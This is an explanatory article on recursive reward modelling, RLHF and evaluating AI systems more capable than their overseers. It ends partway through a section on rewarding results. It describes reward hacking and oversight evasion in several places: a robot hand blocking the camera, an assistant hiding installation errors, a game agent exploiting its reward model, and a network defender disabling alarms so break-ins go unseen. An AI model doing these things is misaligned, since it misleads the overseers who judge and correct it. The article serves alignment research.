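# Recursive reward modelling, hindsight evaluation and policies more capable than their evaluators

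## Reward models, policies and evaluators

Recursive reward modelling is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided. Systems trained earlier help a person evaluate the next system's work, and the person's judgement becomes that system's reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind set out the proposal in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method best known from ChatGPT. Researchers studying the proposal and its rivals ask whether people should judge a system's actions before or after seeing the results, whether a system should earn reward for acting on knowledge that its judge lacks, and what happens once the system is more capable than its judge.

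### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a function that takes the current situation and gives a probability for each available action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. Over many trials it learns to heat the room when the room is cold, although nobody has given it that rule.

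A reward is easy to write down for a thermostat but harder for a robot that scrambles eggs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the egg example to argue for another source of reward. An engineer would have to compute the egg's quality from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce a robot that satisfies the formula without making the eggs the cook wants. The cook, however, can recognise a good scrambled egg.

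Their method needs only that ability to recognise. In experments with simulated robots and Atari games, a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The person could also call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions as its reward. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept comparing clips of the policy's latest behaviour, which stopped the policy from exploiting flaws in an out-of-date reward model.

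The arrangement saves a lot of human labour. Contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. They took three to five seconds on an average comparison and 30 minutes to five hours on a whole task. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

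Developers of language models use the same idea with some changes. The user's prompt takes the place of the situation, and a whole answer counts as a single action. As Lambert describes it, the basic recipe has three steps:

1. Developers train a model that merely continues text until it can answer questions.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number.
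3. The policy writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the recipe, used 33,000 prompts in the second step and 31,000 in the third. In the third step, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. This is meant to limit over-optimisation, where, past some point, training keeps raising the predicted score but stops improving the answers.

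RLHF is now one of several stages of training. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test, developers can reward the policy for passing the check, without a reward model. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reports that it and related methods use a growing share of the computing power that goes into frontier models. But a program can't check much of what people want from an AI system. Evaluators are still as important as before because somebody has to judge whether a business plan is sound or a summary is fair.

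### From choices to scores

A comparison yields only "A is better than B", while reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability of preferring A to B depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

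Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that an evaluator will choose A about 82 times in 100. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

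Developers fit the reward model by finding scores that make people's actual choices likely. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the evaluator in the example picks A, the penalty is about 0.20. If the evaluator picks B, it is about 1.70, and training narrows the gap between the two scores. Over many comparisons, the gap settles where predicted and actual frequencies agree. If people choose A three times in four, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

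As the gap grows, the formula's predicted chance of choosing the worse item falls towards zero, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random. With this assumption, the 82% above becomes 79%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

A more serious limitation is what the score measures. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that a single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the psychology of the person who chose and the design of the screen they used. People's preferences also drift over time, and they can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. The fitting procedure also uses no information about whether the chosen answer was in fact better. If evaluators regularly prefer confident mistakes to hesitant correct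 answers, a reward model that scores the mistakes higher fits the data well, and the policy will learn to make confident mistakes.

### Judging before and after the result

Suppose a financial adviser tells a client to put her savings into a single technology fund. That afternoon, the client gives the advice five stars because the explanation was clear, the adviser seemed to know the field, and she expects a good return. This is foresight evaluation: she judges the advice by the consequences she expects. Five years later she looks at her account and rates the advice again, which is hindsight evaluation because she has now seen the consequences.

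*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight from hindsight ratings by whose beliefs go into the forecast. A foresight rating reflects the value the evaluator expects based on her beliefs after the conversation, which the conversation helped to form. An adviser paid according to same-day ratings can therefore earn more by giving better advice or by raising the client's hopes. Raising hopes does not help if the rating is based on the client's account balance. Liang and colleagues also count a rating as hindsight when the evaluator first sees a model's simulation of what would have followed.

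Foresight and hindsight evaluation differ by degree, according to how much of the outcome is known when the evaluator judges. Most ratings of chatbot answers are foresight evaluations, since the user rates the answer before acting on it. The robot clips of 2017 are closer to hindsight evaluation because the evaluator saw what the robot did. But the clips lasted only two seconds, so the evaluator could only predict whether the robot would fall over in the third.

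Waiting for results causes other problems besides the obvious one of delay. If the client's savings have grown by 40%, but the adviser also told her to pay off a credit card and increase her monthly contributions, and the whole market rose, it is hard to tell which piece of advice, if any, deserves the five stars. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is the problem of credit assignment. Leike and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, where a player wins after a long series of moves and must determine which of them won the match. The client's single fund may well have been a bad bet that happened to make money, and a hindsight rating would still reward it.

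Reinforcement learning handles credit assignment by repetition. The algorithm tries many variations and strengthens the actions that tend to come before high rewards, so luck averages out. One could learn a good deal about individual funds from a thousand clients given different advice, but almost nothing from one client. Leike and colleagues see this as a main attraction of reward modelling, because the user judges only outcomes and the agent works out which actions led to them.

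Alternatively, the evaluator can judge each piece of advice separately, on the day it is given. This spares the learner most of the work of tracing the outcome back to particular advice, and nobody has to wait five years. But the evaluator must already know which advice is good. Leike and colleagues note that when people have to supply this knowledge, for instance by demonstrating the task, the trained agent typically does not end up far better than they are. By contrast, an agent trained on judgements of outcomes can find a move that no human would have recommended.

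### How an evaluator can be weaker than a policy

The evaluator, called the "overseer" in some of the literature, is the person, model, or person helped by a model that supplies the judgements. RLHF works in part because judging an answer is easier than producing one. As Lambert observes, people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. So an evaluator can be somewhat less able than the policy and still be useful. How much less able depends on whether it lacks knowledge, time or the ability to observe what the policy does, since each causes different problems.

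An evaluator who knows less than the policy can see all of the work and still be unable to tell whether it is good. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) cite research in which people missed security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced. They argue that people give poor feedback on hard enough tasks even with perfect information and extra time.

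Even an expert evaluator can misjudge a policy when they see too little of what it does. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, judging its attempts from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping in the images. The evaluators knew what grasping is, but they could not see the depth of the scene.

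*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this shortage mathematically, using the example of an AI assistant that installs software. The assistant can hide error messages by sending them where the computer discards them. When the evaluator sees a log without errors, she does not know whether the assistant left the machine untouched or botched the installation and hid the message. Lang and colleagues assume that she chooses by the logistic formula above, with the value she expects in place of the true value.

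In an invented example, a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched machine 0. An evaluator who sees a clean log believes there is an 80% chance that the machine is untouched and a 20% chance that the installation failed. She therefore values the clean log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1 and a log with a visible error at −5. With a gap of 4, she prefers the clean log 98% of the time. If both installations failed, an evaluator who saw everything would have no preference between them. The reward model accurately learns her preference and gives a higher score when errors are hidden, so the policy learns to hide errors even if it has no intention to deceive.

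When AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, evaluators normally see only part of what the agents do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that nobody can present such an agent's full sequence of decisions to a supervisor, so the interface has to summarise the agent's goals, recent actions and pending choices. The evaluator cannot judge anything the summary leaves out.

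An evaluator with less time has the necessary knowledge and access but cannot use them. Employers often pay evaluators per example, which gives evaluators a reason to cut corners, as Casper and colleagues note. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names two conditions under which human supervision of agents stops scaling: the agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or it operates outside the reviewer's expertise. Adding reviewers with the same training would relieve the shortage of time in the first case but not the shortage of knowledge in the second.

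In practice the shortages overlap. If nobody has time to read a log of several thousand lines, an error in it is about as hard to find as if the log had been deleted. The shortages are still worth distinguishing, especially when interpreting experiments, because a test that limits competent judges' time is weak evidence about judges who could not follow the work even if they had a week.

Casper and colleagues class evaluators' limited time and limited view as tractable problems, which better methods could address within RLHF, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, though they call the line between the two categories soft. The results of Lang and colleagues suggest that the limited view is less tractable than this unless the evaluator can be shown more. They considered a training algorithm that is given exactly what the evaluator saw and what she believed as a result, and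 that corrects for it. In some cases, her choices are then enough to recover the true values, up to a constant. In others, several sets of values fit her choices equally well, and no number of further comparisons made with the same limited view will separate them.

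## The 2018 proposal: agents that help people judge other agents

More comparisons cannot make up for what an evaluator fails to see or understand. Leike and colleagues give several reasons why she might need help from agents trained earlier. Machine code may be too technical for her, and a corporate network or a folded protein may be too complex. A neural network has too many internal values for anyone to read. The effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem appear too late to inform her evaluation.

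### The procedure

The evaluator, whom Leike and colleagues call the user, starts with a task that she can judge alone.

1. She trains an agent, A1, by ordinary reward modelling, judging its results without help.
2. She trains another agent, A2, on a harder task, and judges its results with A1's help. A2's reward model learns to predict these assisted judgements.
3. A2 then helps her judge A3, and so on. At every later step, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate the results of agent A(k).

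An assistant agent, A1, can help the user evaluate another agent, A2, by summarising a large amount of data, supplying background facts, explaining what is happening inside A2, or solving a subproblem the user has split off. Helping with the evaluation is a different task from A2's, not a smaller version of it. For example, if A2 writes novels, A1 might only check their grammar.

One of the paper's two main examples is training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Without help, the user would have to read and judge many whole novels, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts. An assistant can summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess whether the prose flows. Each of these jobs covers one aspect of the book and involves writing far less text than a novel. Most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistant by judging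 its work directly. She then uses the summary and notes to decide how much reward the novel deserves.

The other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Its assistant checks whether the agent ran the experiments correctly and reported the results accurately, and whether the paper is clear, interesting and new. In slides for a talk, Leike (2019) reduced the review to a checklist of short questions, such as whether the proofs are correct, with a thumbs-up as the overall verdict. Leike and colleagues point to peer review as evidence that judging research is often much easier than doing it. But peer reviewers rarely repeat the experiments, so checking that an agent ran them properly may take more work than the comparison suggests.

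In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike explained the recursion using the example of an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert can't follow the whole design, but she can name what she cares about, such as how many calculations the chip performs per second and how hot it gets. She trains a helper agent for each. The helper for heat writes a report on the chip's thermal properties. If she can't judge that report either, she splits its evaluation into parts and trains a helper for each part, continuing until she reaches tasks she can judge directly. Training starts with those tasks and works back up to the agent that designs the chip.

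The result is a tree of helper agents, with people giving feedback throughout. Nobody could consult the whole tree every time the chip designer tries something, so a single reward model learns to predict the tree's evaluation, and the chip designer trains on those predictions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the earlier agents as part of the process that generates the feedback and leaves the rest of reward modelling unchanged.

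Training the agents one after another is easier to explain, but Leike and colleagues think it may work better to train them together, so that each assistant practises on the kind of work it will have to assess. The agents might be copies of one model in different roles. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a single policy learns to split tasks up, solve the parts and evaluate the solutions. It reports evidence that each ability needs its own training signal, so learning to solve tasks does not by itself teach a model to evaluate solutions. However, the system learns to evaluate by comparing its own scoring criteria with verified outcomes, and the 2018 proposal is for tasks where no verified outcomes are available.

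As the chain grows longer, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which managers assess their employees with help from other teams, and more senior managers assess those managers. The user takes part at every level, teaching employees their jobs, teaching managers how to assess employees, and instructing the chief executive. She leaves details to the agents only once she trusts them to handle those details competently.

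### Two assumptions and an exception

The proposal depends on two assumptions, one of which is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most people can learn what others want, and that machine learning, given enough labelled examples, has worked well for other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog.

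The proposal depends mainly on the other assumption, which RLHF already makes, that for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If the assumption holds at each level, an assistant that is less capable than the next agent can still help to judge it, and the user can work her way up to tasks far beyond her own abilities. Leike explained in the interview that an assistant's task should be easier than the main agent's because the assistant evaluates rather than produces, and because it deals with only one aspect of the result.

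Leike and colleagues acknowledge an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Suppose an agent must say whether 2,047 is a prime number, and it answers "no". The answer gives the user nothing to inspect, so she can check it only by solving the problem herself. They say the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to find. If the agent adds that 2,047 is 23 × 89, the user can check the answer with one multiplication.

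The repair works well here because the explanation proves the answer, but many explanations fall short of proof. An agent that advises against a merger can give only true reasons and still omit the most important consideration, and a user would have to know the subject to notice. For questions like this, the assumption depends on how well the assistants can find what an explanation leaves out.

### Letting the agent find the method

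As in ordinary reward modelling, the user judges outcomes and leaves credit assignment to the agent. If she has some idea of which steps lead to a good result, she can also teach the reward model to give partial reward for those steps, which is called reward shaping.

An agent that chooses its own methods will sometimes surprise the user, in good ways or bad. In the interview, Leike contrasted move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have made, with an agent that OpenAI trained to race a boat in a computer game. The boat was supposed to finish the course quickly, but the agent earned points for passing over buoys, and the buoys in a small lagoon kept reappearing, so it circled there and never finished the race. Both agents did something a person would not have done, and only the user's goal makes one surprise good and the other bad. To reward the good surprises,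 the user must be able to recognise them. This is the subject of research on informed oversight, in which the evaluator has to know everything the agent knows that is relevant to the judgement.

Judging by outcomes also has drawbacks, since some outcomes take longer to appear than any training run lasts. Everitt and colleagues imagine asking an AI system how to keep the climate healthy for the next hundred years. The user could follow its suggestion for a century and then reward it, but by then the reward would be useless for training and the bad advice might have done great damage. Assistants don't remove this difficulty. They can help the user inspect a novel or a chip design as soon as the agent finishes it, but the gene's effects on the ecosystem won't have happened yet, so assistants can only help her predict them.

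Feedback on outcomes also comes after the fact. Leike described an agent playing the Atari game Hero, in which the player gets points for shooting spiders. The agent learned to stand close to a spider, start to shoot and then turn away. The reward model predicted a hit and gave the reward, but the spider survived and the agent did it again. As in the 2017 experiments, feedback that continues during training can correct such a flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw before anyone can correct it, which is harmless in a game.

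It matters a great deal when a single mistake is unacceptable. Leike and colleagues mention a personal assistant that sends an email it should never have written, a robot that injures a person standing nearby, and a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. An agent must learn to avoid such outcomes without ever causing one, and feedback on past outcomes cannot teach it that. They suggest three remedies:

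- The user can judge hypothetical events. A model could generate videos of them, although these might leave out important details or make no sense to her, so Leike and colleagues suggest that descriptions in words may be more practical. People learn about many dangers in the same way, from stories.
- The agent can plan ahead with a learned model of its surroundings. The reward model scores the outcomes that the agent predicts for each plan, and the agent drops plans that lead to bad ones.
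- A separate model can learn which actions to block outright. Blocking can be safer than a penalty, because an agent will accept a penalty of 100 if it expects the same action to earn it 150 later.

With all three remedies, the judgement comes before the event instead of after it. The reward model in the second must score situations that the agent has never been in, but machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only for situations similar to their training data. The third requires somebody to know in advance which actions could lead to disaster. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this adds to the user's burden, and suggest that she may need assistants for this too, trained by the same recursive method. For the most dangerous actions, the proposal therefore loses part of its main attraction, that the user need not know how actions lead to results.

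### Missing criteria and accumulating errors

When the user splits an evaluation into parts, they must cover everything she cares about. If she overlooks one aspect, the new agent may do anything with it. Suppose her checklist for the fantasy novel covers plot, grammar, characters and prose but not originality. An agent could then earn full reward by rewriting an existing novel with different names. More training would make the problem worse, because the agent would get better at satisfying the items on the list.

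Leike and colleagues hope to use recursive reward modelling to choose the evaluation criteria as well. One agent could propose a list of criteria and another could point out what it omits, or developers could reward proposed lists according to how the resulting work turns out in the real world. In the interview a year later, Leike expected human experts to write the lists for a long time, and called agents that propose the criteria "very, very far future stuff". He also thought that many tasks would need only about three to five levels of helpers.

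Mistakes can also pass up the chain. If the agents at the bottom learned from slightly wrong judgements, they will give slightly wrong help, and the agents above them will learn from judgements that are wrong in further ways. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the errors grow from level to level or developers can design training to correct them, for example by consulting several assistants at once or training agents to search for one another's mistakes. Later researchers have tried to calculate how errors build up along such chains. In 2019, Leike said his team had not done much work on the question.

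Leike and colleagues compare the argument for trusting the last agent in the chain to mathematical induction, in which one proves a statement for the number 1 and then proves that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Here, the user can check the first agent, A1, directly, and each aligned agent helps to produce the next. But induction loses nothing between steps, while each agent may be only nearly as well aligned as the one before it. In that case, as Leike and colleagues say, the argument fails after enough steps unless something limits the total loss of alignment.

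Thirteen months after the paper appeared, nobody at DeepMind had built the recursive part. Leike described it as "only in the idea stage" and said it was hard to test because a suitable task had to be too difficult for people to evaluate without assistants, yet easy enough for the AI systems of the day to learn. Few tasks met both conditions in 2019. Researchers could create one artificially by using a chess beginner as the judge. She would struggle to see quickly whether a position is checkmate, and an assistant could help by colouring the squares under attack. Leike thought this would show how well an agent learns from judgements that are sometimes wrong, but that easier experiments could show the same thing. He also said it was more urgent to find out whether reward modelling works reliably without recursion, since a tree built from unreliable parts would fail too. He had worked on these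 methods for four years when he left DeepMind for OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*).

### A plan and its largest weakness

Leike and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve, to argue that assistants extend what a user can judge. Suppose for simplicity that the user's verdict is either pass or fail. Write $x$ for what the agent produces and $\varphi(x)$ for the statement that $x$ passes. Ordinary reward modelling then resembles the search for something that makes this formula true:

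$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x)$$

In words, there is an $x$ that passes. Many well-known problems have this form, such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly by following it. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions NP and the class of quickly solvable problems P, and most believe that NP is larger. Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that evaluating is often easier than producing.

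One assistant adds a second part to the formula:

$$\exists x\ \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

This means that there is an $x$ such that, for all $y$, the pair passes. Leike gave an example in the comments under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post that announced the paper on the forum LessWrong. One agent proposes a plan, $x$. Another agent names the largest weakness of the plan, $y$. The user considers whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is, and then passes or fails the plan. The planner wins if the plan passes, and the critic wins if it fails. In the numbering used above, the critic is A1 and the planner is A2. (Leike's comment has the numbers the other way round.)

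Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new computer system. The planner could propose switching everything over in one night or running both systems side by side for a month. The critic can make three objections: the staff will lack training, the hospital will lose records that doctors enter during the switch, or the plan will cost too much. The user would not have thought of all three, but she can assess any one of them when she hears it. The critic raises the lost records against the one-night plan, and she agrees that this rules it out. She accepts the month-long plan despite the critic's best objection, which is its cost, so that plan makes the formula true.

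The user has to assess only one objection to each plan, although the formula covers all of them. If the critic always picks the most damaging objection and the plan survives it, the plan would survive the others. This reasoning fails if the critic misses the lost records. The user then approves a bad plan, and the planner learns to propose more like it. The comparison also assumes that the user correctly assesses each objection she hears.

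Each further level of assistance adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write practically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of these, and infer that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* later proved that recursive reward modelling reaches at least PSPACE, a result summarised in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

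These results describe agents that play perfectly. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in the comments that the analogy is loose because training does not find the best action at each step. If computer scientists are right about these classes, no physical computer can solve all PSPACE problems in a reasonable time, so no trained critic will always find the most damaging objection. This is a serious limitation, because an argument that the method is safe under perfect play does not show how imperfect agents will behave. The formula explains why a critic helps the user, but it gives no estimate of how much a mediocre critic helps.

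### Iterated amplification

The announcement called the paper a new research agenda. Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI safety, asked in the comments whether the agenda was part of Christiano's existing programme, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modelling recursively. Christiano's programme centred on iterated amplification, which he and two colleagues had published a month before the DeepMind paper.

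In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a person who has to answer a hard question and can consult several copies of an AI agent. She splits the question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and she combines their answers. The agent then trains to predict the combined answer. At first the agent's answers are random and she has to rely on herself, so the agent learns to answer the questions she can answer alone. With that help she can answer slightly harder questions, and the agent learns to answer these too. The person and the copies together remain slightly more capable than the single agent, which keeps learning from them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the agent learns to imitate the person and her helpers.

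Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It also needed far less expert input, since it learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program written by the researchers did the splitting, not a person, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems.

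They also wrote that in many important applications they would expect to learn a reward function from the person and her helpers, and train the agent to maximise it. This is very close to recursive reward modelling. Christiano (2017) had already described the idea in slides from January 2017 as "bootstrapping reward functions" for reinforcement learning. An expert trains a weak agent, the two work together to find better decisions than the expert would find alone, and they repeat the process.

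Leike replied to Dai that he was not entirely sure how the two proposals were related. When his team developed its ideas, it had understood amplification as something quite different. By the time of the exchange, he thought amplification was so broad that it was "not obvious" to him what would fall outside it. Christiano replied that iterated amplification is a general framework with two alternating steps, each using the other's output. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by letting a person or system use many copies of it. Distillation trains a single efficient agent to match the more capable combination. He wrote that recursive reward modelling fits this framework, but that as far as he knew the DeepMind team had arrived at it mostly independently.

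Christiano valued the framework because it divides one problem into two. If amplification and distillation each keep an aligned agent aligned, then repeating them any number of times does too. He expected at least one of the two steps to contain almost all of the difficulty. In recursive reward modelling, amplification is the user judging with her assistants' help, and distillation is training the next agent on those judgements. Amplification has failed if the judgements miss relevant criteria, and distillation has failed if the agent exploits its reward model.

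Dai was therefore largely right that the loop was not new. But the DeepMind paper gave a much more detailed account of what could go wrong with reward modelling, and it had a different focus. Leike said in 2019 that OpenAI and the research organisation Ought concentrated on systems that answer questions, whereas his team wanted to train agents that act in the world over many steps.

### Judging results or copying reasoning

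Leike's team at first thought amplification was the method called "imitating expert reasoning" in the paper. The paper's example question is how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live in Denmark, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. With invented figures of 6 million people, two pineapples a year and two weeks of storage, the answer is about 460,000. An agent that imitates the expert learns to ask those three questions and combine the answers in the same way.

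Recursive reward modelling lets the agent choose its method. An agent asked for an estimate might use import statistics or a method that nobody has thought of. The user then judges the estimate, perhaps with one assistant that looks up trade figures and another that checks the arithmetic. She splits up the evaluation rather than the task, a difference that is easy to miss. A reader of the announcement asked how splitting 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into smaller sums would fit the formula with $x$ and $y$, and Leike replied that this was an example of imitating expert reasoning.

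The better method depends partly on how well the expert reasons. If her way of estimating pineapples is poor, an agent that copies it will also estimate poorly, though faster and without tiring, whereas an agent rewarded for good estimates can improve on her. If she reasons well but cannot tell a good estimate from a bad one, copying her is better. Leike and colleagues think that imitation could produce agents that are easier to understand and trust, but that it may not be economically competitive.

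The advantage in understanding may be smaller than they suggest. Christiano and colleagues tested a version in which the agent learned only to predict final answers, and they note that it may solve the problem completely differently from the person who split it up. To keep the reasoning visible, developers would have to train the agent to write out the steps and make sure that it actually uses them. Users of recursive reward modelling may also give feedback on how an agent reasoned, but Leike and colleagues warn that this could be difficult if nobody can interpret the policy.

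### The user outside familiar situations

In both methods, everything the agents learn ultimately comes from human judgement. Dai objected in the comments that this judgement may not be safe to rely on, because people are known to judge sensibly only within a narrow range of circumstances. A very intelligent AI system pursuing its reward could change the user's surroundings so much and so quickly that they fell far outside that range. Her judgements might then be as unreliable as a machine learning model's on unfamiliar data, and the system would still treat them as the standard.

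Leike agreed that the problem was important. He wrote that developers need to be confident that the user's values are sound, or at least that she notices when her judgement is unreliable and asks for help or hands the decision to some other process. But the paper does not address this problem. It focuses on aligning a single agent to a single user because he considered this the hardest technical part of alignment.

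Dai did not accept this division. He asked Leike to imagine a user who is herself an AI system. Her learned preferences give sensible answers in a small region and a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses outside it. Another agent tries to satisfy those preferences as well as possible and ends up in the region of random guesses. If alignment means doing what the user's preferences favour, the agent is aligned, yet many people would find the result unacceptable. In Dai's view, one cannot even define alignment to a single user without saying what should happen when her judgement fails. He suggested that Leike could defend the research as practice on an easier problem, with a user assumed to be safe, as long as he made clear what would remain unsolved. Dai later argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that even an "aligned" AI could corrupt human values without intending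 to.

Assistants partly answer this objection, because they can tell the user facts she lacks and could warn her that a situation is unlike any she has judged before. But she trained them on her own judgements, so they have no independent standard for what she ought to want in that situation. In the 2019 interview, Leike described a similar limit for an agent that writes a book on moral philosophy. A reader can judge whether the book is new, interesting and intuitively plausible. But if the book is right, she may have to change her values, and Leike did not know how to evaluate whether the change was for the better.

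## The dispute over actions that work for reasons the overseer cannot see

An agent may discover an action that reliably works even though it is hard to find out why. Christiano called such an action X in 2019, in a long exchange with Dai in the comments on Christiano's essay about how to design rewards. The essay imagines an overseer who must decide how much reward each action deserves. Christiano and Dai disagreed about how the overseer should treat X. Christiano eventually said this was partly because they kept switching between different training methods without noticing.

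The best-known action of this kind is AlphaGo's move 37, from the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. Some professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. An overseer who scored each move by her own understanding of Go would have given move 37 a low reward, and the agent would have learned not to play it. AlphaGo's training instead rewarded winning, so nobody had to understand the move for the agent to learn to play it.

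Go is an easy case because the rules determine who has won, so a program cannot win by making a lost position look won. Few tasks have such an objective test of success. Without one, the overseer can limit rewards to actions whose good results she foresees, reward results that look good to her, or try to find out everything the agent knows about an action and judge it on that basis.

### Rewarding only what the overseer foresees

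Christiano's essay begins with foresight. When a decision's effects come too late for training, he saw no real alternative to basing the reward on what the overseer expects to happen. She can let the agent act and watch the short-term effects before setting the reward, but these only inform her forecast.

Such forecasts are hard even for small decisions. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether Alice should have a cup of coffee. The overseer could estimate how happy Alice will be in a year with and without the coffee, then subtract, but both estimates are so uncertain that the difference is mostly noise. Christiano therefore suggests asking the overseer to compare the two actions directly. But Alice will either drink the coffee or not, so the overseer can observe the short-term effects of only one action and must guess those of the other.

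In an earlier proposal by Christiano, an overseer gives an action a high rating only if she herself can anticipate good consequences from it. Dai assumed that this rule applied to everything the agent did, and asked why the overseer couldn't just give an action a low rating if she couldn't follow the reasons for it.

Christiano answered that the agent would then never take action X. He thought it plausible that people behave intelligently partly because they rely on regularities they can't explain. In medicine, for example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. A hospital that approved only treatments with a known mechanism would have gone without it. A developer who insists on foresight gives up such discoveries and builds a less useful product than a less careful developer who keeps them.

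This objection depends on competition. One participant in the exchange said that human-level reasoning would be fine if nobody else were building AI systems with more powerful reasoning. The objection also depends on how much the overseer can foresee with help. The assistants in recursive reward modelling are supposed to extend her foresight. A strong Go program could have shown her that move 37 improved AlphaGo's chances, but she would be trusting a program whose evaluation she couldn't follow either.

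Christiano also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" was a clear rule, because every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that she doesn't. Dai suggested that she ask herself how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it. She would sometimes approve an action with bad side effects, but she would make the same mistakes if she took all the decisions herself.

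Christiano thought the two situations were different. A person who makes a sophisticated decision usually understands why it works, and she would choose a harmful action that looks excellent only by bad luck. Training an agent searches a vast number of possible behaviours for those she rates highly, so it can find the rare harmful ones that would fool her. He added that a person who ran a powerful search herself would be in the same danger.

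### Rewarding results that look good

The overseer could instead accept X because it worked. Christiano illustrates the risk of doing so with an agent that defends a computer network. The owner gives the agent a high reward when nobody appears to have broken in, so the agent searches for actions that it predicts will lead her to believe the network is safe. It can do this by stopping intruders or by disabling the alarms that would reveal them.

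Some invented numbers show how the reward can favour the worse defender. Let $s$ be the share of attacks that a defender stops and $h$ the share of the remaining attacks that it hides. The network then looks safe after this share of attacks:

$$s + (1 - s)h$$

Defender P stops 95% of attacks and hides none, so the network looks safe 95% of the time. Defender Q stops 60% and hides 90% of the rest, which gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90, or 96%. Suppose there is also a defender R, which uses only measures that the owner understands and stops 80%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the three produce these results:

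| Defender | Attacks stopped | Break-ins hidden | Break-ins visible | Network looks safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 950 | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| Q | 600 | 360 | 40 | 96% |
| R | 800 | 0 | 200 | 80% |

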